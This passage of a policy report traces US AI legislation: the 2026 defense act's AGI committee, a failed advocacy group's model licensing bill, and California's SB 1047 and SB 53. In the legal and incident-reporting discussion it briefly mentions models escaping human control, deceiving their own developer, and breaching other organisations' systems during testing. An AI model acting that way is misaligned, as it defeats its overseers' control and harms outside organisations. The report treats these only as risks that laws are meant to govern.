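Most of the other changes expanded the committee's work on safety. Its first duty is now to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks. The enacted section adds technical guardrails to the ethical ones in Rounds's bill, and calls for the committee to consider how commanders could override an AI system. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defenses against its use. The enacted section leaves out Rounds's suggestions for paying for AGI through loans and purchase commitments.

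The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The defense secretary had to establish it by April 1, 2026. It must meet at least every three months, and its report, which must include a public, unclassified part, is due on January 31, 2027. The section expires at the end of 2027.

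Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30 that the secretary had set up the committee or that it had met, but the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send junior officials to write a report that satisfies Congress and avoids the difficult questions. If it meets quarterly, the committee might hold only three or four meetings before the report is due.

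Their worry is reasonable given how the Pentagon has staffed similar work. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on a Government Accountability Office audit.

On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter, he suggested that the committee study whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect secret AI development in China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). If the report arrives on time, the new Congress will have it within a month of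 first meeting. If it also answers such questions, it would help Congress prepare an AI law, although Congress ordered it mainly to prepare the Pentagon.

### What the defense bill can carry

Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act, and outside groups have learned to use the annual bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped keep a section on assessing the Pentagon's AI models in the bill through the final negotiations. For the 2027 bill, With Honor (2026), a group that supports veterans in Congress, proposed giving the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsibility for threats from AGI.

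But the armed services committees write the bill, and they have the most freedom with matters they already control. The cyber commission's staff wrote eight drafts on the military, and all eight entered the 2021 act in some form. The staff also wrote 13 drafts meant to make the wider technology market more secure, on subjects including liability, product labels and a national privacy law. Only two of these entered the act, one as a study of cyber insurance and the other as a strategy for securing email. Other committees handle most of those subjects, and the armed services chairs usually seek those committees' agreement before accepting such text.

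The commission had tried to solve the problem with one of its drafts, which would have created a cybersecurity committee in each chamber with exclusive jurisdiction over the subject. Existing committees would have had to give up some of their power, and neither chamber adopted the draft.

Members can get around these boundaries by presenting a general problem as a military one, but this changes the resulting law. In October 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would regulate AI developers through their Pentagon contracts. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill covering companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it to be significant. These serious duties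 would apply to a company only as a large military supplier, so they could lapse if it fell out with the Pentagon. The Pentagon left Anthropic, one of the leading developers, out of the agreements it signed in May 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 bill had the same focus. According to the committee's June summary, it would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, create a central record of AI incidents and set security standards for AI agents. These changes would apply only within the Pentagon, not to hospitals or banks that used the same models.

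The last obstacle is the final negotiation, in which a few senior members decide what stays in the bill. In 2025 Trump and leading Republicans wanted the defense bill to stop states from regulating AI. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that members of both parties resisted and negotiators left the measure out. Supporters of AI regulation welcomed that decision, but negotiators had dropped the research resource the same way a year earlier. This year some members also sought stricter export controls on AI chips in the bill. The negotiated text can run to thousands of pages and appear days before a vote, so members have little time to respond if their provisions have been dropped.

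The annual defense bill can include legislation on subjects far from defense when key lawmakers agree. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for 2027. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also contains a State Department bill, the annual intelligence bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act. A law on frontier AI could be included in a later year's defense bill, but its sponsors would first have to win over the leaders of the commerce committees, who would otherwise expect to write it themselves.

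## Model AI bills written by advocates, 2023 to 2025

Groups outside government have to find sponsors for their bills, whereas the cyber commission had sponsors among its own members. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft of a federal law on advanced AI and began taking it to congressional offices. The group ran out of money a little over a year later. Also in spring 2024, the Federation of American Scientists tried a cheaper approach, paying authors for short legislative proposals. People who work on AI policy still disagree about whether such efforts most lack finished text, advocates to promote it, politicians who care about the problem, or good timing.

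### A licensing law for advanced AI

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* announced that they hoped to pass a law while interest in AI was high, and that they would tell policymakers openly about the risk of human extinction. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated March 11, introduced its model bill and invited congressional offices to use all or part of it. CAIP formally launched the bill on April 9 with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

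The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a Senate-confirmed head. It would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, at first based partly on how much computation the final training run used. The blogger thezvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
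|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion calculations) | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training if the system scores too high on set tests |
| High | Able to pose major security risks, or close to the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within a year | Meet rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

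A high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and for deployment. A substantial change to any of these would require a new application. Developers of specialised systems, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages. A randomly chosen panel of three officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", would score all other applications within 60 days. To train a model, a company would have to predict what the model could do and explain how the company would respond if the prediction was wrong. To deploy a model, the company would have to show that the model behaved as intended and could be shut down by the company.

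The panels could also consider an applicant's reputation. Thezvi, who supports strict rules for the most advanced systems, worried that this would favour insiders and let officials punish companies they disliked. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would fail most of the deployment tests because their developers cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies. The bill still required officials to weigh the benefits of openness, but left them to resolve the conflict between those benefits and the tests.

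Under the bill, developers would owe the public a duty of care and would often have to pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. If several companies had contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model's behaviour was unforeseeable. Anyone who trained a high-concern model after the agency had refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be only a misdemeanor. As thezvi pointed out, this gave reckless developers a reason not to apply.

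The emergency powers were the bill's most far-reaching provisions. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director and a former product safety litigator, accused Chilson of exaggerating. He wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. He also argued that a government with no legal authority to act might hesitate too long in an emergency, or overreact and nationalise the whole industry.

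Some of Chilson's criticism was fair. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the law normally bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again. Under the bill, a rule would have counted as new if the agency changed one important number by 20 percent. Even thezvi wanted to delete that clause. He also asked an acquaintance with political experience to read the bill without any background. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted, "a very good v1", but thought it a serious mistake to build a new agency when an existing one could do the work.

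### What drafting settled

Staff in Congress kept asking which department would run the proposed office, Green-Lowe recalls, so CAIP studied how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, seemed a natural host because it already worked on AI, but it does not regulate anyone, and its employees told CAIP they did not want to start enforcing AI safety rules. Green-Lowe doubts he would have learned this from academic papers. The group concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office.

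This is good evidence that writing a bill exposes problems that advocates can skip in a white paper, although CAIP found the answer by talking to NIST's staff. An agency's reluctance need not be decisive, since Congress can give it a job it does not want.

The bill left several questions open. It set no application fee, left most of the permit criteria to the agency and did not specify what would make a system an "extremely high" concern. It let the agency require insurance, but Green-Lowe admits that CAIP never worked out how much a developer should carry. Some of these gaps were deliberate, because the technology was changing quickly. But these were also the points companies and safety advocates were most likely to disagree on, so a sponsor would still have had to negotiate them.

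### Who took it up

*Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from the day after the launch, quotes a Politico Pro report that the bill had no sponsors in Congress. Thirteen months later, Green-Lowe described the group's achievements at length in an appeal for donations but did not mention a sponsor for the bill.

Green-Lowe did report other successes, including 406 meetings in Congress by CAIP, which had about six full-time staff on average. Three offices, which he would not name, accepted CAIP's edits to their own AI bills, but none of the bills passed. Some offices invited the group to suggest measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Green-Lowe was asking for money when he wrote this, and outsiders cannot check the claim about edits. If that claim is accurate, the model bill may have helped most by giving CAIP's staff the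 expertise to improve other people's bills.

The group also scaled back its proposals. In July 2024 *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) proposed cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. The following April the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a second version of the model bill, which exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would examine each model, and a smaller government office would check their work before issuing a permit. Green-Lowe described this version as friendlier to Republicans.

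The closest thing to CAIP's bill in Congress came from Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican. On December 19, 2024, he introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. He was about to retire, and the bill expired with that Congress two weeks later. The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times CAIP's threshold for medium concern. The office would have had 90 days to review a model and could have blocked its release. Like CAIP's bill, it would have let the office hire experts outside the usual civil service rules and made sellers of advanced chips check who their customers were.

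But the office in Romney's bill could consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It had no authority over a model that might escape human control, which was one of CAIP's main concerns. The bill's table of contents lists no section on liability or emergency powers. Romney and his colleagues had published a two-page framework the month CAIP launched, so the two groups of drafters may simply have reached similar answers independently. Green-Lowe notes that Romney put the office in the same part of government as CAIP had, but does not claim credit for that choice.

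Other bills have since filled gaps that Green-Lowe complained about. In May 2025 he wrote that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had never turned their one-page 2023 framework into legislation. That September, Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would place a testing programme in the Energy Department. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would create a Commerce Department officer to license private auditors, much as CAIP had proposed in 2025.

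### Why the group closed

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left in May 2025. The year before, donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour Zoom calls. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest in AI safety. He says none gave a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment.

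Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, later argued that donors give too little to advocacy. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* cites his argument but also quotes him as saying that Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress too. At least one big funder was therefore willing to fund advocacy, though not CAIP's. CAIP had also made hiring mistakes, and most of its founding volunteers left within months of the first professional hires.

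Green-Lowe had planned for a long wait. He wanted Congress to know and understand the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP's) proposals well by the time a disaster or public pressure made members want to act. CAIP closed before that happened. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that in the group's last normal week, staff finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry. A cost estimate is one of the last steps in preparing a bill, and by then CAIP had nobody left to present it to Congress. Keeping a proposal ready for an unpredictable policy window means paying people to promote and update it for years, which costs far more than writing it.

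### Fifteen proposals from a sprint

The Federation of American Scientists' *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited applications by March 29, 2024. The Federation wanted practical, bipartisan ideas and encouraged teachers, labour organisers and journalists to apply, as well as lawyers and AI researchers. Successful applicants worked three or four hours a week with a mentor from the Federation, attended a few sessions with experienced policymakers and got help with editing. The Federation paid $1,500 for each accepted proposal. It hoped to let participants pitch to congressional staff but did not promise that anyone would take up their ideas.

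The Federation of American Scientists' *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) contains fifteen memos. Six are about education and two are about health care. Only a few deal with the dangers of advanced AI, including one on a system for reporting AI incidents and another on early warnings of threats to national security. The memos are white papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words rather than bills. One proposes a research programme on AI teaching tools and names the agency to run it, but leaves open whether Congress should pass a new bill or add language to another one.

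Green-Lowe praised the early-warning memo because it specified a budget, a staff and a place in government. A member of Congress who liked it could have sent it directly to the Office of Legislative Counsel. The fifteen memos cost $22,500 in stipends, at $1,500 each. That is less than CAIP spent in a week, but it excludes what the Federation paid for its own staff's time.

No law can yet be clearly traced to the sprint. In September 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) celebrated the House Science Committee's approval of three AI bills on education, small business and research at less well-funded colleges. The Federation had endorsed the bills, but its announcement does not link them to the sprint. The memo writers had other jobs to return to, and busy offices easily forget a memo when no one is advocating for it.

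### What tax law allows

Tax law gives think tanks a reason to publish white papers but not draft bills. Many are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's work. Since "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose to follow a spending limit instead. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission each year, plus smaller shares of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with CAIP's budget could have spent about $230,000 a year on lobbying.

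Asking a member of Congress to support a specific proposal counts as lobbying even if nobody has introduced it yet. A charity may therefore write a bill and urge a senator to sponsor it, but it has to count the cost towards its lobbying limit. It does not have to count the cost of a study that concludes one law would be better than another, provided that the study sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The same exemption covers technical advice that a committee requests in writing.

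Green-Lowe is right that researchers are far more timid than these rules require. The tax code allows a charity to say which agency should enforce an AI law and how many inspectors it would need.

CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby without limit for its cause and do some campaigning, but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. It endorsed two candidates for Congress. Some organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, run both a 501(c)(4) and a charity. CAIP was setting up a charitable partner when its money ran out, and delays at the IRS were holding up a private donor's contribution.

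### Testing proposals before drafting them

A ready proposal can pass in a crisis whether or not it suits the problem, as several of the surveillance powers did in 2001, so the choice of what to draft matters a great deal. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), Nick Marsh tried to choose by working out what each proposal would do in different futures. Marsh was a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and published the essay on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with him.

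Marsh described four ways AGI's arrival might go. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other. In Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it to make AI safe. Companies lead in the other two, with some concern for safety in Plan C and very little in Plan D. Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest and the least likely. He thinks a good early policy makes Plan A or B more likely without doing much damage if the world ends up in C or D.

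Two policies passed. The first would create a joint House and Senate committee to investigate AGI for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. The second would have the government keep a register of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them, and develop equipment that lets a data center run existing models but not train new ones. If the United States and China ever agreed to stop training larger models, they would need a way to verify it without switching everything off.

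Marsh was unsure about five other ideas, several of which are popular in Washington. Chip export controls, for example, might slow China down, but they encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. He had similar doubts about controls on chipmaking equipment, data centers secure enough to resist foreign spies, preparations to sabotage rival data centers, and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI.

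The results depend heavily on the ranking of the four plans. Someone who believes a lasting American lead is safer than a deal with China would keep export controls and might drop the retrofitting plan. The joint committee is easier for both sides to accept, and Congress can create one without the president's signature. Established committees guard their jurisdiction, as the cyber commission found, but a temporary committee that only investigates would threaten them less.

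### The "orphaned" policies

Marsh wanted to narrow the list of proposals, while Green-Lowe thought the field had plenty of good ideas but too few people turning them into usable documents. In 2025 he listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody, as far as he knew, had fully worked out or promoted. Some have since moved forward, and a few were less neglected than he suggested.

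| Policy | Form it would take | Progress on text |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of extreme AI profits | Company charter | None identified |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | Justice Department letter | A 2026 draft bill covers only cyber threat information |
| Strict liability for AI harms | State laws | A federal version in CAIP's own bill |
| Visas for AI researchers | Law or regulation | A sprint memo on visas for company founders |
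| Compulsory insurance | Law | A power to require it in CAIP's bill, with no amount |
| Grants for safety research | Spending bill | None identified |
| International crisis hotline | Agreement between governments | None identified |
| Monitoring of AI chips | Law | Bill text from several senators |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Treaty or law | A US policy statement on nuclear weapons, but no ban |
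| Compliance with safety standards | Company pledges | 2026 bills with compulsory audits |
| Access to models for researchers | Company pledges | A sprint memo on legal protection for researchers |

Chip monitoring has advanced the most. Green-Lowe mentioned Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and Romney's bill had already included reports from large data centers. Safety standards have also gone further than the voluntary pledges Green-Lowe had in mind. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 2026 draft under which licensed auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety plans. The same draft would let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, a much narrower exemption than letting them agree on safety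 limits.

Only about half of the list needs an act of Congress. The rest needs a company's lawyers, a Justice Department official or a foreign government, so writing more bills would not help much there. One reader also objected that most ideas should be dropped before drafting, because some would prove useless or harmful. Green-Lowe replied that he did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but that people should not spend five or ten times as long on the ideas. By his count, the United States had about 200 full-time equivalents in AI governance research and 56 in advocacy. He decided which jobs belonged in each category, and he ran an advocacy group that was short of money.

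### Text, advocates, political will or timing

Screening synthetic DNA is a useful test of these arguments, because most people in the field favour it and a bill already existed. Under such screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA would check their customers and orders, so that a terrorist could not use AI to design a pathogen and then buy the parts by post. CAIP endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024, which would have provided $5 million to develop such checks. Green-Lowe was appalled that no other group was listed as a supporter, and took this as proof that the field had too few advocates.

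*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argues that policymakers mostly do not understand the danger and that more effort should go into persuading them. It cites DNA screening, which is still not compulsory even though it appeared in the Trump administration's AI plan. By the essay's count, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, and only about three had gone on to propose serious measures. The essay discloses at the start that its author runs an organisation that does this kind of persuasion.

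Both want more advocacy and stand to benefit from it. They are still persuasive on DNA screening, because the text was available and Congress did nothing with it. CAIP's own bill supports the same conclusion, because it lacked a sponsor. But the essay still favors preparation. It predicts that even an alarming incident will be too ambiguous to change many minds by itself, and it recommends that advocates have their analysis and contacts in place beforehand.

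Gabsherm, who is developing a playbook for advocates, similarly writes that "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing." This overstates how developed the proposals are, since many exist only as white papers and CAIP's bill left blank the numbers that were hardest to set.

Anton Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the problem with the first wave of advocacy was its timing. Safety groups saw a window after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and, in his view, asked for more than was politically possible. They wanted rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, so the costs to companies were obvious at once and the public saw no benefit. He also argues that some warnings, especially about AI and biological weapons, went beyond the evidence and made later warnings less credible, and that the failed campaign for SB 1047, a California safety bill,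 left opponents who knew one another and had practised their arguments. He would have put the effort into government bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, which could build expertise and trust until the risks were clearer.

Green-Lowe draws the opposite lesson from the same period. He says Congress was alarmed and ready to listen in spring 2023, but the safety movement had no concrete bill to offer and no network to support one. His group published its bill a year later. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he also argues that Republican staff were not hostile to the subject even in 2025. He thinks the mistake was relying on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which only one party supported.

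Leicht, who worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, had a less obvious interest in his conclusion than Green-Lowe had in his own. He is right that a failed bill can do lasting harm, and the reaction to the emergency powers CAIP proposed shows how easily an ambitious draft attracts opposition. But his alternative has also proved fragile, as the government has since reorganised the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its mission. He also concedes that his advice assumes dangers will grow gradually and give some warning. If they arrive suddenly, waiting for clearer evidence could leave Congress with no bill ready to pass.

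In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone suggests making a better public case for AI safety and looking for measures that also serve goals governments already have, such as defence against cyberattacks. Meanwhile, she suggests writing blueprints for rules that are not yet politically possible. Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so she too is recommending something close to her employer's work. People can criticise and revise a blueprint privately without demanding a vote on it, which avoids some of the backlash Leicht describes. Someone still has to take responsibility for it, because senators and their staff change jobs, new models make the thresholds in old drafts obsolete, and the group that wrote it may, like CAIP, be gone when Congress wants to use it.

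## California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

No member of Congress sponsored CAIP's model bill, but in August 2024 advocates in California got a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, through both houses of the state legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. SB 53 reused many of SB 1047's definitions and some of its duties, but left out the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

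### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the author of SB 1047. In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose or back it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, names three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group.

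The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it was being followed.

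Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

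SB 1047 would have had companies judge their own models rather than apply for permits, which CAIP's bill required. The state attorney general could have sued them afterwards for failing to take reasonable care. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million the first time and $30 million after that, plus damages. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

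Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The veto and the expert report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any California law had to rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

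But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the advice while there was still time to amend the text.

Newsom then asked three academics to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill and looked for lessons in how governments had handled earlier technologies.

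One case was the internet, which its designers built for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about its weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, but it spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted him, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and they were very expensive to fix once the network had grown. Bommasani and colleagues concluded, "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." In Kingdon's account a window closes when politicians lose interest, but here it also closes because the technology becomes harder to change.

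In the tobacco and oil cases, companies hid what they knew. Cigarette companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt even though their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may not share these motives. The comparison is also imperfect because tobacco companies hid harm that was already happening, whereas the worst harms from AI are still predictions. The comparison is a good argument for making companies disclose what their tests find, but a much weaker one for any particular limit on releasing models.

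The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluation of models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because companies' terms of service often forbid this. Newsom's main concern had been thresholds based on measures such as computing power. The group called these imperfect but often necessary, and advised the state to keep updating them.

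### What survived in SB 53

Wiener's new bill started in 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. In July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third.

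| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Kept, with a new revenue test |
| CalCompute | A plan, if the state funds it | The same | Kept |
| Safety plan | In place before training, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published, and binding on the company that wrote it | Narrowed |
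| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Narrowed |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Narrowed |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks | Narrowed |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No rule | Dropped |
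| Shutdown ability | Required | No rule | Dropped |
| Yearly audits | Required from 2026 | No rule | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Created | No board | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | No separate report | Published by the time of release | Added |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No separate report | Regular summaries sent to the state | Added |

SB 53 also reuses some of SB 1047's wording. Both bills define an AI model in the same terms, use the same computing threshold, and exclude harm caused by information that people could easily get elsewhere.

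The text also changed considerably in its last three months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that in July the committee proposed yearly audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, but the final law requires none. The July text would also have made companies publish their assessments of risks from internal use, whereas the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets them send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The final law is broader in one respect, because it defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, down from more than 100 in the July text, or more than $1 billion in damage.

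SB 53 did not answer Newsom's main stated objection. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, regardless of where people use them. Its revenue test focuses the law on large companies even more than SB 1047 did. The biggest changes were to the bill's requirements and penalties, which suggests that these mattered more to Newsom than he said in his veto message. The experts' support for thresholds also made it easier for him to accept one.

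### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature had already passed the stronger bill in 2024, so only the governor's decision changed. Howlett would call this a discretionary window.

No disaster preceded SB 53, but there was new evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Newsom had also promised safety rules in his message vetoing SB 1047 and chosen the experts who would advise on them, so rejecting a modest bill based on their report would have been awkward. Leicht counted better-organised opponents among the drawbacks of SB 1047, but the campaign for that bill also produced Newsom's promise and much of the text of SB 53.

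Early in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from the 781 AI bills then pending in the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. In July the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The defeat gave companies more reason to negotiate over what a state law would contain.

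Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that states such as California were clearly going to regulate, so the only question was how. He credited much of OpenAI's success to governors, who worried that a strict law would shrink their states' share of the AI economy. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), said OpenAI had consistently tried to weaken both California bills. OpenAI also subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interest had engineered the governor's decisions.

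Trade groups still fought the narrower SB 53 that summer, and the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). After that vote, the bill needed only Newsom's approval to become law.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and much of the evidence on how it has worked is still confidential. Companies must publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. They also send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office's first anonymised summary is due from January 1, 2027, so there is no official public count of incidents yet. A similar summary of whistleblower reports is due from the attorney general at the same time.

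A low count of reported incidents would not prove much, because the final law defines an incident narrowly. SB 1047 and the July text of SB 53 would have required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, but the signed law requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model breaking into another organisation's computers would usually not count as an incident unless someone was hurt, the damage passed $1 billion, or the model had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI has since asked for a broader duty in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which proposes that companies notify the victims when a model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and does material harm.

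The published documents may look much like what companies released before. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, and a company can meet the reporting duty with the "system card" that developers commonly release with a new model. But a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own plan or makes a materially misleading statement about it. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers, so the threat of bad publicity probably does more to make them comply.

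By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues had already pointed out that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. If that continues, dangerous models could fall below the definition's computing-power threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition directly, but now the legislature has to pass another bill to change it.

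### New York and Illinois

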